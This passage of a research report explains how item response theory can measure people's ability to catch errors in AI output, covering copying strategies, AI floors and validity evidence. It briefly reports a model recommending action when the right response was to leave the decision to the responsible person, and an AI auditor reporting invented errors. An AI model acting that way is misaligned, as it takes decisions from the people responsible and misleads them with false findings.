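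The item difficulties can mislead too. *Face Identification Proficiency Test Designed Using Item Response Theory* (2021) describes the same problem in judging whether two photographs show the same person. Observers who tend to answer "different" when unsure do better on pairs that show different people, so those items look easier. Comparing item difficulties between groups that differ in this tendency is therefore not valid. Similarly, planted errors would look easier in a group of auditors whose training had made them suspicious, even if they were no better at telling errors from correct output.

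Two abilities may still be too few. Maertens and colleagues reanalysed their headlines with a network method and found four groups, two of real headlines and two of fake, divided by subject. One fake group covered government conspiracies, and the other covered science and left-wingers. On a 16-item version, four factors fitted better than two. Errors in AI output could split by type in the same way.

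When reviewers can answer "not sure", they also differ in how readily they choose it. *Psychometric Analysis of Forensic Examiner Behavior* (2019) handles this with an item response tree, which splits each verdict into successive decisions and estimates each examiner's tendency at each decision. Examiners differed most in how readily they dismissed material as having no value for comparison and in how readily they reached a conclusion, which the model estimated separately for matching and non-matching pairs. A reviewer of AI output who answers "not sure" to every difficult item avoids false alarms without showing any skill, and a tree would separate that caution from accuracy.

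### Checking fit and dimensionality

The quiz study by Sharma and colleagues shows how to check these assumptions. About 2,400 students gave 311,227 answers to its 539 questions. Some of the questions closely resemble planted errors because they restated a point from the lecture with a mistake in it, to catch inattentive students.

The researchers checked the answer key first, because a wrong key makes an easy item look hard. Most of the class had disagreed with the key on 90 questions. A second reading of the lecture transcripts showed that the key was wrong on 28 of those questions.

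They then found that the two-parameter model fitted far better than the one-parameter model, and that adding a third parameter for guessing barely improved the fit. To test individual items, they used infit, a statistic that compares the scatter of the answers with what the model predicts and equals about 1 when the two agree. Only 8 of the 539 questions had an infit above 1.3. They checked local independence with Yen's Q3, the correlation between two items' residuals, which are the answers minus the model's predictions. Q3 exceeded 0.2 in absolute value for 1.1 per cent of pairs and was no higher for questions from the same session. Several errors in one document would be a harder test of local independence than separate questions in one lecture.

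To estimate how many factors underlay the answers, they used parallel analysis, which keeps only factors that explain more variance than factors in random data would. On a block of frequently answered questions, one dominant factor remained.

The test passed all of these checks but measured individual students poorly. Its reliability was about 0.60, partly because most of the questions were too easy. Students also tended to answer "true", which made false statements harder. They were right in 64 per cent of their answers to false statements, compared with 77 per cent for true ones. A test can still have a single dominant factor when most people share this tendency, as 77 per cent of the students did, because a shared tendency changes the difficulty of the items and a second dimension appears only if people differ enough in how strong their tendency is. A test of error detection could therefore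 appear one-dimensional even if everyone who takes it is too trusting.

### Allowing for strict and lenient markers

Some tests ask reviewers to explain what is wrong or to write a correction, and someone then has to mark the answers. One marker may give two points where another gives three. The many-facet Rasch model adds the marker to the scale:

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − δ − λ − τ_k

P_k is the probability that the answer gets mark k, θ is the reviewer's ability, δ the difficulty of the item, λ the severity of the marker and τ_k the difficulty of the step from mark k − 1 to mark k. Suppose an average marker who gives an answer either two or three points is equally likely to give each. With a marker half a unit more severe, the chance of three points rather than two falls to 38 per cent. The model estimates λ for every marker and adjusts the estimates of the reviewers' abilities for it.

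Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2025), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, applied a version of this model to 6,312 ratings of news summaries, most of them written by AI systems. Fifteen trained raters had scored the summaries from 1 to 7 on accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality. In this version, θ stood for the quality of a summary instead of a person's ability. Each rater had their own steps, which also made it possible to identify raters who avoided the ends of the scale. Some raters were consistently severe and others lenient, and adjusting for this changed the ranking of the systems.

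The adjustment works only if markers grade some of the same answers. If one marker sees only the night shift's answers and another only the day shift's, there is no way to tell from the data whether low marks come from a strict marker or a weak shift. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish advise having several people mark each piece of output, with overlap between markers across the whole set. The model also treats a marker's severity as fixed, but in their data a marker's estimated severity varied with the system that had written the summary.

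Although these raters were judging AI output, their severity estimates do not show whether they can tell an accurate summary from an inaccurate one, because severity is closer to a criterion than to sensitivity.

### Ability alone and ability with an AI

Researchers were using IRT to study people working with AI by 2023, but at first they studied beliefs. In *Capturing Humans’ Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) asked 203 people to answer sets of 12 trivia questions and to estimate their own score and that of either another person or an AI. They used these estimates to model how able people thought the other person or AI was, and how difficult they thought the questions were for that person or AI. Before getting any feedback, people expected an AI to score 3.0 points more than themselves on average, and another person 0.8 points more. They also expected an AI's performance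 to vary less from topic to topic. Such beliefs could make reviewers careless, but measuring them does not show how many errors a reviewer would catch.

Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, used IRT to measure people's performance with and without AI. They reanalysed data from ChatBench, in which 667 people gave 11,008 answers to 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People first answered three questions alone (six in one part of the experiment), then nine more while chatting with either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B. People alone were right 55.5 per cent of the time, GPT-4o alone 71 per cent and Llama alone 39 per cent. After adjusting for question difficulty, Riedl and Weidmann found that working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points and working with Llama by 16.

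Their one-parameter model gives each person two abilities. For answers given alone, the chance of success depends on θ − β, where θ is the person's ability without the AI and β is the question's difficulty. For answers given with an AI, it depends on κ − (β + γ), where κ is the person's ability with the AI and γ is the change in difficulty due to the AI. If κ and θ were the same ability, a simpler model with one ability per person would predict just as well.

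Riedl and Weidmann compared the two models by how well each predicted answers left out of the fitting. The model with two abilities did better by 50.9 on a logarithmic scale, about five times the standard error of 10.2. Letting the questions differ in discrimination brought no reliable further gain (13.7, with a standard error of 13.6).

The overlap between the two abilities is less certain. Their correlation was 0.34 in the main analysis (95 per cent interval 0.15 to 0.54). Among people who had answered six questions alone, which measures θ better, it was 0.64 (0.48 to 0.79). Even at 0.79, θ alone would leave 38 per cent of the variation in κ unexplained. However, when Riedl and Weidmann estimated solo ability separately from the two sets of three questions, the two estimates correlated at 0.82 (0.61 to 0.98). Some of the gap between 0.64 and a perfect correlation may therefore reflect differences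 that arise between any two sittings, even without an AI.

Riedl and Weidmann split the questions by whether the person's AI, working alone, got them right more than half the time. People did better with the AI than alone on both kinds of question, though they gained less on those the AI usually got wrong. Collaborative ability on the two kinds of question correlated at 0.80, with an interval from 0.53 to 0.96. Riedl and Weidmann interpret this as one skill that includes getting useful material from the AI, checking it for errors and relying on it to the right degree. If they are right, a tester could learn something about how people handle an AI's mistakes by watching them use its correct answers.

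There are two reasons to be cautious about that reading. First, the analysis measures both collaborative abilities as gains over the same solo baseline. Someone who did badly alone has room to gain on both kinds of question, which would produce some correlation even without a shared skill. Second, an AI that usually fails a question alone may answer it correctly after a better prompt, in which case the person had no error to catch.

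A more direct sign of checking comes from people who gave a provisional answer before consulting the AI. Riedl and Weidmann looked at 1,395 cases in which either the person's first answer or the AI's usual answer was right, but not both. They added the share of correct first answers that people kept to the share of correct AI answers that they adopted. The sum was 1.47. It would have been 1 if people had kept or switched answers regardless of which was right, so they had some ability to tell the better answer from the worse one.

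But κ covers much more than error detection, including how well people write prompts. Riedl and Weidmann had a language model rate the prompts for signs that the writer was considering what the AI knew and needed to be told. People with higher ratings did better with the AI, but not reliably better alone. The difference between the two effects was 0.65 on the ability scale, with an interval from 0.02 to 1.26, and under looser statistical assumptions the interval included zero. So a person could have a high κ because their prompts rarely produced wrong answers, and still be poor at noticing the ones that did appear.

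The estimates describe a population and are too imprecise to rank individuals. The typical standard error of a person's solo ability was 0.91, larger than the standard deviation of 0.85 between people, and Riedl and Weidmann make no claims about individual users. Both AI models date from 2024. Each person worked with only one of them, so the study can't show whether people who work well with one model also work well with another.

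### Judgement and deference

Riedl and Weidmann also analysed an older experiment in which people received advice from an AI but could not talk to it. Its 1,621 participants gave 65,840 answers. They either judged whether book or beer reviews were positive, or answered reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. 283 people worked alone, and 1,338 saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and in some cases an explanation, before responding. Everyone who did a task with the AI saw the same advice, so the researchers knew exactly when it was wrong.

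| Task | Questions | AI's accuracy | Effect on accuracy when the AI was right | Effect when the AI was wrong | Spread of judgement (SD) | Spread of deference (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book reviews | 50 | 84% | +6.3 points | −10.9 points | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Beer reviews | 50 | 84% | +11.3 points | −13.2 points | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| LSAT questions | 20 | 65% | +24.7 points | −14.2 points | 0.77 | 0.73 |

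On all 23 questions that the AI got wrong, people who saw its advice did worse than people working alone. Averaged over all the questions, people with the AI did better than both people alone and the AI alone. Riedl and Weidmann treated the questions as a sample to test whether this advantage would hold for other questions of the same kind. It did for the two review tasks. For the LSAT, the advantage was 4.2 points with an interval from −2.1 to 9.9, so another set of 20 questions might have shown no advantage.

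The last two columns of the table come from a model that gives each person two numbers, judgement and deference. A person's chance of success depends on judgement plus deference when the AI is right, and on judgement minus deference when it is wrong. This has the same form as splitting θ_W and θ_C into skill and suspicion. People varied in deference nearly as much as in judgement on beer reviews and LSAT questions, and about half as much as in judgement on book reviews.

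If judgement and deference are unrelated, these figures imply that the correlation between success with correct advice and success with wrong advice is about 0.6 for book reviews, 0.1 for beer reviews and 0.05 for LSAT questions. On the last two tasks, a person's success when the AI was right would barely predict how well they resisted its mistakes. Those two correlations are far below the 0.80 in the chat experiment. Riedl and Weidmann attribute the contrast between the two datasets to the difference between conversation and one-way advice, but the tasks, the AI systems and the way of calculating the correlation also differed.

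Reviewing a finished AI draft is closer to the one-way experiment, so differences in deference are likely to distort reviewers' accuracy scores, as differences in suspicion distorted Ana's and Ben's. Suppose two people have average judgement, but one has a deference 0.7 above average and the other 0.7 below. They answer questions that someone average in both would get right half the time, whatever the AI advised. If the AI is right on 84 per cent of the questions, the deferential person gets 61 per cent correct and the sceptical one 39 per cent. If the AI is right on only 30 per cent, the deferential person gets 43 per cent correct and the sceptical one 57 per cent.

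## When test takers can use an AI themselves

Suppose Joel takes a test of error detection at home. He pastes the AI's draft and its source into another AI system, asks for a corrected version and submits the reply unread. If the reply is right, he gets full marks, and his d' and estimated ability will both be high because they depend only on which items he got right. But his score measures how well the second AI detects errors.

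Current models check well enough for this to work in at least one technical field. *MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026) gave 12 AI models calculations of radiation doses and similar quantities, presented as a colleague's work, and planted one error in half of them. Five models caught at least 96.7 per cent of the errors and wrongly flagged at most 4 per cent of the correct calculations. Those rates imply a d' of at least 3.6, compared with Ben's 1.64 in the earlier example. Most of the planted errors were large, though. In a test of a subtler error, a missing correction for distance, the three best models tested caught it in all 20 worksheets, but three weaker models each missed it in 16 to 18. How much Joel gains by copying therefore depends on which model he uses.

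Estimates of how many people use AI to answer vary widely. *What's an effective way to curb genAI use by job candidates?* (Dobson, 2026) reports on a University of Waterloo study of standardised hiring assessments, in which fewer than 3 per cent of applicants admitted to using AI in 2024 and over 23 per cent in 2025. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) found AI use in under 10 per cent of responses to paid online surveys on one recruitment platform, Prolific, and over 80 per cent on another, Mechanical Turk.

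Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers, all weekly ChatGPT users, to 712,930 submissions, rather than relying on admissions or detection software. Of these workers, 68 per cent had used ChatGPT for a study at least once, but it had helped with only 1 per cent of the submissions. Five per cent of the workers accounted for 64 per cent of the assisted submissions. If test takers copied from an AI in the same pattern, the group's average score would barely change. But the scores of the few who copied would no longer measure their own ability, and an employer who hires from the top of the list would be likely to encounter them.

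### The AI floor

Peh and colleagues define a "cheap strategy" as a way of answering an item that takes little effort and none of the skill the item tests. Examples are sending the AI's reply unchanged, pasting the task in pieces, passing each new message on to the AI, and making mechanical edits to its reply. An item's AI floor, c, is the pass rate of the most successful cheap strategy.

Their model assumes that a person who has the skill an item requires will pass it, and that a person who lacks the skill falls back on the best cheap strategy and passes with probability c. Let F be the probability of having the skill, which follows the two-parameter model. The chance of passing is then

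P = F + (1 − F)c = c + (1 − c)F

This is the three-parameter model, which psychometricians introduced to allow for guessing on multiple-choice tests. Guessing among four options gives every test taker at least about a 25% chance of passing an item. With an AI, that minimum can be anywhere from 0 to 1, and it is 1 when the AI always solves the item, so everyone passes.

A floor reduces what an item reveals about a person. In general, an item's information is the square of the slope of P, divided by P(1 − P). At the item's own difficulty F is ½, so P is (1 + c)/2 and the slope is (1 − c)a/4. The information is therefore

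(a²/4) × (1 − c)/(1 + c)

Without a floor it would be a²/4, so the item keeps a share of (1 − c)/(1 + c).

With c = 0.25, that share is 0.75/1.25, or 60 per cent. In the earlier example, 25 items, each with a discrimination of 1.2, gave a standard error of 0.33 for a reviewer whose ability equalled the items' difficulty. This floor raises the standard error to 0.43, and the test needs 25/0.6, or 42, items to bring it back to 0.33.

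The test loses more information about weaker reviewers, because more of their passes come from the AI. The share of information kept at any ability is 1 − c/P. For a reviewer two units below the difficulty of these items, that share is only 20 per cent, so the standard error of their ability estimate rises from 0.60 to 1.35. A test with this floor can hardly distinguish someone with no skill from someone with a little.

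Peh and colleagues admit that the model's assumption is a simplification. Real candidates mix strategies, edit parts of a reply and sometimes fail tasks they could do. Many people who lack the skill will not copy at all. If one in four of them copies on items with a floor of 0.9, the average pass rate among the unskilled is about 0.23, but the copiers pass nine items in ten and the others hardly any. This also breaks local independence, since one decision to copy affects every item. A tester should therefore plan for the full floor, even when few candidates are likely to copy.

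### Testing an item before use

Testers usually estimate the third parameter, c, from candidates' answers, which works badly. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) explains that c is an item's pass rate at infinitely low ability, where there are no candidates, so estimating it always requires extrapolation. Adding other items does not help, because each item has its own c.

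An AI floor is easier to estimate, because the tester can carry out the cheap strategies before any candidate sees the item. Peh and colleagues call this the Copy & Paste Test. It goes as follows:

1. Fix the version of the AI model and its instructions, and choose the highest floor the test can tolerate.
2. List the cheap strategies that a candidate could use on the item.
3. Run each strategy several times and mark the results like any candidate's work.
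4. Calculate an upper confidence bound on each strategy's pass rate.
5. Admit the item if even the highest bound is below the chosen ceiling, and otherwise revise it and start again.
6. Check that a careful person can get full marks, since an impossible item would also have a low floor.

The fourth step requires many runs. A strategy that passes 45 per cent of the time has a 5 per cent chance (0.55⁵) of failing five times in a row. Five runs without a pass therefore show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the floor is below 0.45. At that floor, the item would keep just 38 per cent of its information. Lowering the bound to 0.10 takes 29 runs without a pass, the smallest n for which 0.9ⁿ is below 0.05.

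| Ceiling on the floor | Information kept at the item's difficulty | Items needed to replace 25 with no floor | Runs needed, if none passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 90% | 28 | 59 |
| 0.10 | 82% | 31 | 29 |
| 0.20 | 67% | 38 | 14 |
| 0.25 | 60% | 42 | 11 |
| 0.50 | 33% | 75 | 5 |

The run counts in the table are for a single strategy. Peh and colleagues divide the 5 per cent error rate by the number of strategies tried, because each additional strategy adds a chance of a misleading result. With four strategies, a ceiling of 0.10 requires 42 runs of each, or 168 in all. Their routine screen uses five runs, which catches items that the AI can easily do but, as they acknowledge, does not establish that the floor is low.

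A new model or a change in the item's wording can change the floor, so the tester must repeat the test after either one. After a model change, the tester must also put the old and new scores on one scale. This procedure suits tests in which candidates use an AI supplied on the test screen. Candidates at home can use any model, so the floor of a home test is the pass rate of the best model available to them.

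### What the simulated runs found

Peh and colleagues ran about 700 simulations of low-effort strategies in the last week of October 2026, using one current commercial model. They were designing 16 questions for their item bank and a 10-task check for beginners. They pasted the whole task into the model in 326 runs and pasted it in pieces in 260. Most of the remaining runs involved tasks in which new messages arrive.

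The tasks most relevant to error detection gave the model a draft containing errors, along with its source. The model corrected every error in all ten runs of one set and all five runs of another. If correcting the errors is enough to pass, ten passes out of ten put the floor, the chance that a test taker with no skill passes by using the model, above 0.74 with 95 per cent confidence. An item with that floor would keep at most 15 per cent of its information about test takers whose ability matches its difficulty.

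Other common ways of making a task harder did not stop the model either. It used facts that the designers had hidden behind a button once someone pasted them in. It got a multi-step calculation right in all five runs and pointed out a conflict between two figures in all ten runs. Hints meant for the candidate also helped the model. In one task, the right response was to leave a decision to the person responsible for it, and two sentences in the materials pointed towards this. The model mostly handed the decision back when those sentences were included, but recommended a course of action in 7 or 8 runs out of 10 without them.

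Ten of the 16 items in the bank met the designers' admission rule when tested against a plain copier, a candidate who pastes the task into an AI once and submits the reply. Two of these ten qualified by design, without any runs. Only three of the ten still qualified in every condition when Peh and colleagues tested them against the strongest low-effort strategies they could construct from the same runs. One of the three was a checking item, so a checking task can have a low floor even when candidates have an AI. But the designers keep their items secret, so other testers cannot learn how they achieved the low floor.

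Some of the low floors depended on the model making, by default, a mistake that a careful person would remove, so that people who copied its output failed the item. On the task described earlier, adding six facts cut the model's fault rate from 9 in 10 to 4 in 10. This raised the pass rate from copying from about 0.1 to 0.6 and cut the information kept from 82 to 25 per cent. With ten runs of each version, chance alone would produce a difference this large about 6 per cent of the time. When the designers pasted the new version into the model in pieces, the fault still appeared every time, so a tester who tried only that strategy would have missed the rise in the pass rate.

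In November, Peh and colleagues graded 155 plain-copier runs on 12 items. One run reached the passing standard, on an item they have since revised. Another 85 reached the basic level below it, with correct and safe work, and 69 fell short of that level. These results are encouraging, but they are weak evidence about any single item. With 13 runs per item, the average here, even zero passes would show only that an item's floor is below 0.21. The runs also did not include the stronger strategies that had disqualified seven of the ten items in at least some conditions.

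All of this evidence comes from simulated candidates and one model. The designers revised their items against that same model until they passed, so the results for the final versions are optimistic. The designers also have a commercial interest in the test. Their AI assistant marked the October runs, and nobody else can check the marking because they have not released the transcripts. They propose a field study in which some people are told to copy and others to work carefully, which would show whether simulated floors predict real ones.

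### Harder items

Many testers will first try to write items that the AI fails. Hume, in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, describes such an attempt at the AI company Anthropic, where over 1,000 applicants for engineering jobs had taken a test in making code run faster. Applicants were allowed to use AI. By May 2025, more than half would have scored higher by leaving the whole task to the company's own model. The next model, Claude Opus 4, beat almost all of them within the four-hour limit. Hume rewrote the test to start where that model had begun to struggle, but Claude Opus 4.5 then matched the best human result within the new two-hour limit.

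Hume next tried a problem based on some of his own hardest work, which the model solved when it had longer to think. It finally failed on a set of puzzles in a tiny, artificial programming language unlike anything engineers normally use. Hume reports that early scores agree well with the quality of candidates' past work, but he regrets losing the realism of the original.

Tests of error detection face the same trade-off. *M-GATE* (2026) includes a task in spotting grammatical errors, with items chosen because models get them wrong. It scores models by the correlation between their verdicts and the truth, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best models reached only 0.36 on these items but scored between 0.68 and 0.94 on items not chosen this way. A test built from such items would have a low floor and would be a poor measure of how well a person catches ordinary errors. It may still suit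 an employer who already uses AI for a first check and needs people to find what it misses. The items would need replacing as models improve.

Making the material longer is only a limited defence against AI use. *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026) tested Gemini 3.0 Pro, an older model, on 60 documents containing 180 planted errors. The model found 50 per cent of them when given one document at a time and 2.8 per cent when given large batches. In the large batches it also reported errors that were in none of the documents, such as a "telepathic squirrel". A candidate who pasted in everything at once would fail badly, but pasting in one document at a time is hardly more work.

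### Switching the AI off

If candidates don't use an AI, the floor falls to the score they could get by guessing. Asking them not to use one is easy but only partly effective. In the Waterloo study that Dobson describes, warning candidates that AI was prohibited and that the employer might review their answers lowered admitted use to about 10 per cent. Xu and Malkin tried several measures, including requests and disabling copy and paste, which reduced AI use but did not always improve data quality. Sanctions may also be rare. Sehgal and colleagues found 60 AI-assisted submissions that had reached a payment decision in studies that explicitly banned AI, and the researchers running those studies had paid for all 60.

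Testing people in a supervised room is more reliable but costs more. Since March 2026, ACCA, a professional body for accountants, has held its scheduled exams at test centres, except in countries that have none. ACCA's *FAQs on the limited availability of remote exams* cites concerns about the security of remote exams.

Even a perfectly enforced ban on AI changes what the test measures. In the chat experiment that Riedl and Weidmann analysed, people's ability alone was only moderately correlated with their ability with an AI. The AI also helped weaker people most, narrowing the gap in skill by roughly 59 per cent. The gap would also narrow if people simply adopted the AI's answers, though Riedl and Weidmann argue that their participants did more than that. An employer whose reviewers always have an AI could therefore choose the wrong person by using an unaided test. The unaided score is more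 useful to a safety team that wants a human check independent of the AI, because a model can miss errors in other people's work that it would not make itself. In Nusrat's test of the missing distance correction, Claude Opus 5.5 applied the correction in all 20 of its own calculations, but when shown only the final number, it accepted 6 of 20 results that lacked the correction.

### Questions about the candidate's own work

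A compromise is to let candidates use an AI for the task, then switch it off and ask them about what they submitted. This is fairly realistic, since clients and managers ask such questions. In *Explain Your Code*, Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion (2026) did this with 247 students on an operating systems course. Students could write their programs with AI, but then had 16 minutes in a recorded room to answer three questions about specific lines. An AI examiner asked the questions and a separate AI graded the answers.

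Students' scores for explaining their code had almost no correlation with the quality of the code (−0.07, interval −0.21 to 0.06), but they did correlate with the students' average grades across their degree (0.42, interval 0.29 to 0.52). The questions evidently measured something other than code quality. It may have been understanding of the program, but fluent writing and general academic ability would also produce a correlation with grades. Sarne and colleagues have not compared the AI's grades with those of human examiners.

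In *greCAPTCHA*, Payan, Gyevnár and colleagues (2026) gave 31 researchers eight questions about one of their own papers and eight about a paper they had first received the day before. For some questions, they had to pick the accurate version of a claim from altered ones. A randomly chosen score on a researcher's own paper was higher than a randomly chosen score on an unfamiliar paper about 90 per cent of the time. But telling authors from recent readers is easier than telling someone who checked an AI's draft from someone who skimmed it. Payan and colleagues also stress that being able to verify a paper does not show that a person did verify it.

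Peh and colleagues mark a follow-up answer as right if it correctly describes what the candidate submitted, even when the submitted work is wrong. This limitation matters a good deal for error detection, because a reviewer who read an invented citation and believed it could pass the follow-up. The questions catch people who did not read what they sent, but the tester still needs the marked draft to see whether candidates found the errors. Five of the 16 items in the bank relied on such questions alone to stop someone who simply copied, and four more relied on them alone against stronger strategies. Peh and colleagues note that the questions may favour fluent readers and writers.

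### Information that arrives during the task

A tester can also withhold information that the right answer requires until partway through the test. Suppose a candidate receives a draft report to check and, ten minutes later, a message from the finance department correcting one of the source figures. A candidate who pasted the draft into an AI at the start and submitted its reply cannot have the right figure, so that strategy scores zero even with a better model. The task is also realistic, because information often changes while people are working.

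The guarantee does not extend to a candidate who also pastes in the new message. Three of the bank items held up against someone who pasted once but not against someone who relayed every message. Relaying requires the candidate to keep watching the screen, but an AI agent that operates the browser would remove that effort. Xu and Malkin found no participants using such an agent at the time of their surveys, but a tester who relies on late information now needs to count it among the low-effort strategies.

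## Gathering evidence that the scores are valid

A test that nobody can pass by copying from an AI could still measure the wrong thing. People might score well because they know the subject, read carefully or reason well in general, all of which existing tests can already measure. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* describe five kinds of evidence that can distinguish between these explanations: the content of the test, how people arrive at their answers, the test's internal structure, its relations to other measures, and the consequences of using it. For each kind, the tester should decide before collecting data which result would count against the test.

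### The nearest existing instruments

No published test of error detection seems to have evidence of all five kinds. Three searches of arXiv for papers since mid-2025, and one general web search, found no test that was devoted to catching errors in AI output and scaled with item response theory. The searches did not cover PubMed, so they could have missed a test for doctors or nurses. The commercial test by Peh and colleagues includes checking tasks, but its supporting evidence still comes from simulation.

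The instruments closest to a test of error detection measure what people know about AI or how they say they use it. The Generative AI Literacy Assessment Test (*GLAT*, 2024) asks students 20 multiple-choice questions on topics such as how language models produce text and who owns AI-generated images. *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (Markus, Carolus and Wienrich, 2025) presents a longer knowledge test, the AI Competency Objective Scale (AICOS), built mostly from questions in earlier tests and online courses. *How to Assess AI Literacy* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses questions about classroom situations for Taiwanese teachers, who also rated their own skills. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (Lau, Low and colleagues, 2026) uses only self-report, asking people how far they verify AI output, try to learn how AI works and reflect on its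 effects.

| Instrument | Items | People | Internal consistency | Relation to another measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *GLAT* | 20 questions | 355 students | 0.80 | Weight of 0.22 in predicting chart-reading scores with a chatbot (83 students) |
| AICOS, by Markus and colleagues | 51 questions | 514 people in Germany | 0.83 | Correlation of 0.42 with a five-question technical quiz |
| Teachers' test, by Zhang and colleagues | 18 questions | 288 teachers | 0.85 | Correlations of 0.07 to 0.24 with self-ratings |
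| Critical thinking scale, by Lau and colleagues | 13 self-ratings | 1,341 in six studies | 0.92 (290 people) | Correlation of about 0.25 with accuracy in fact-checking (191 people) |

The two multiple-choice tests for the general public and for students do not require anyone to find an error. One GLAT question comes close, describing an AI summary of a research paper and asking what to do next. The best answer is to check the summary against the paper, but students do not have to check it themselves.

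### Content

To gather evidence on content, the tester first lists the types of error that AI systems make in the work concerned, with a rough frequency for each. A log of reviewed output can supply this information. The tester then gives the test items to subject experts who have not seen the answer key. The experts should find the planted errors, agree that the clean items are correct and sort the errors into the intended types. It counts against the test if the experts dispute the key, or if an error type common in the log hardly appears among the items.

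Markus and colleagues had two specialists independently sort questions into six areas of AI literacy. The specialists agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.72 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The team then cut 107 questions to 51, mainly on statistical grounds, but kept six with poor statistics because no other questions in the test covered the same content. The makers of an error-detection test would face the same choice if, say, items whose error is a missing warning discriminated poorly between strong and weak test takers. Dropping those items would raise the test's reliability but leave out an important part of the construct.

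Test takers' opinions are weaker evidence. For the GLAT, three researchers reviewed a list of 25 concepts taken from 19 documents, and 200 students then rated whether the questions were relevant, clear and broad enough. Average ratings ranged from 4.2 to 4.6 out of 5. But students who don't know what a subject includes can't tell what is missing from a test of it. Similarly, reviewers who have never thought about omissions would not notice that a test of error detection included none.

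Content that suits one use can also be wrong for another. Zhang and colleagues object that GLAT questions on tokens and retrieval would mostly test whether teachers had encountered the technical terms, and teachers can use AI well without knowing them.

### Response processes

A reviewer can flag the right item for the wrong reason. The tester can check for this by asking reviewers to say what is wrong with each item they flag, recording which sources they open, and having some of them think aloud. If high scorers explain the errors no better than low scorers, or respond mainly to style, the score is not a valid measure of error detection.

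People may be responding to style rather than to the errors themselves. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), students described how they recognise false AI output. Slightly under half of the comments mentioned answers that seemed inconsistent, illogical or unexpected. Nearly a fifth mentioned answers that were too long, too general or off the point, and one student listed "using big words to make it seem intelligent". An invented citation in a short, plain answer has none of these features, but a planted sentence may have one by accident if its author writes less smoothly than the AI. A simple check is to hide the source document and ask a separate group to find errors that only the source should reveal. If their d' is clearly above 0, they are detecting the errors from something other than the source.

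Lau and colleagues designed a task that gives some information about how people reach their answers. A chatbot based on GPT-4o showed 191 people six true and six false statements, and they answered "correct", "incorrect" or "unsure" for each. For half of the statements, the chatbot linked to a page with relevant evidence. For the rest, it gave no link, a broken link or a link to an irrelevant page. Each additional point on the 1-to-5 critical thinking scale was associated with accuracy 6.9 percentage points higher.

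High scorers' advantage was only 3.5 points per scale point when the link worked, which could be chance (p = 0.12), compared with 10.3 points when there was no usable link. If they did better because they used the evidence, their advantage should have been clear when the link worked. Lau and colleagues suggest that high scorers looked for evidence elsewhere, which is possible. But "unsure" counted as a wrong answer, so people who were more willing to commit to an answer could also get more right. High scorers may also have already known more of the answers. The researchers did not measure topic knowledge, and ten people said that they had relied on what they already knew.

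Experiments can test a proposed process by changing one step in it. In *Detecting Error in AI-Generated Text*, Flores Cruz (2026) showed people AI-written passages containing inconsistencies, at 100, 300 or 600 words per minute. People at the slowest speed caught more inconsistencies than people at the fastest. Flores Cruz concludes that slower presentation improves detection, but people at the slowest speed were also more willing to flag things, and speed had no reliable effect on sensitivity. The extra hits may therefore reflect a lower criterion. Designers of timed tests should check for the same effect, since a tighter limit could change how suspicious people are without making the test a better measure of skill.

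Recordings of brain activity are of limited use for validating a test. *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (2026) compared the brain signals of 27 people when they saw false and correct words in AI output. The participants recognised between 86 and 91 per cent of the errors, depending on the type. This comparison can show what happens when people in general notice an error, but to support a test, researchers would need to show how the signals of good and poor detectors differ. That is difficult with a small group that missed few errors.

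### Internal structure

The tester should state in advance how they expect the items to group together, choose the final items using one sample, and check the grouping in another. It counts against the test if the expected grouping doesn't appear in the second sample, or if the test combines scores for different types of error into one total when the correlation between those scores is near zero.

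A second sample matters because questions selected using one group's answers may fit that group partly by chance. Markus and colleagues chose their 51 questions using the answers of 514 people and then assessed the model's fit on the same answers, which overstates the fit. Zhang and colleagues designed their test around four areas but found three factors, which they confirmed on the same 288 teachers. The GLAT's questions were selected in one sample and item response models were fitted in another, where a single factor was enough. Lau and colleagues confirmed their three-part structure in two new samples, of 376 and 290 people.

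The headline test by Maertens and colleagues is closer to error detection and a better model for measuring it. They predicted how scores on real and fake headlines should be related, then checked the test's structure again in a much larger sample.

A model with a single ability and a model with six both fitted the AICOS well (CFI 0.980 and 0.985, where 1 is perfect), so good fit alone doesn't settle whether to report one score or several. The correlations between the six sets of questions ranged from 0.27 to 0.54. Dividing each correlation by the square root of the product of the two sets' reliabilities, to allow for measurement error, raises the range to 0.44 to 0.76. The areas are clearly related, but someone strong in one can be weak in another. Separate scores would need more questions than a short test has. In the 18-question version of the AICOS, the six scores have reliabilities of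 only 0.39 to 0.56.

A test can have good overall reliability and still be imprecise at the ability levels that matter for its use. The GLAT is most informative for people 0.8 units below average, where its information of 5.31 implies a standard error of 0.43. It measures strong users much less precisely. A safety team choosing the best few reviewers would need a test that is most informative near the top, so low information there would count against using a test like the GLAT.

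A test's factor structure may also differ in a new group. *The Agency Gap in AI-Supported Writing* (2025) used GLAT scores to predict how learners wrote with AI help, and relied on the published evidence because its sample was too small for a new factor analysis. That is reasonable in exploratory research, but a firm that assessed its auditors with a test developed on students would have more at stake and would need data from auditors.

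### Relations to other measures

If a test measures error detection, its scores should correlate well with scores on other tasks that require people to find errors, and less with measures of other things. Two questionnaires can correlate just because both ask people to describe themselves, so the tester should include measures in different formats. If the test's scores correlate with people's confidence in their ability to detect errors but not with the errors they catch, it is not a valid measure of error detection.

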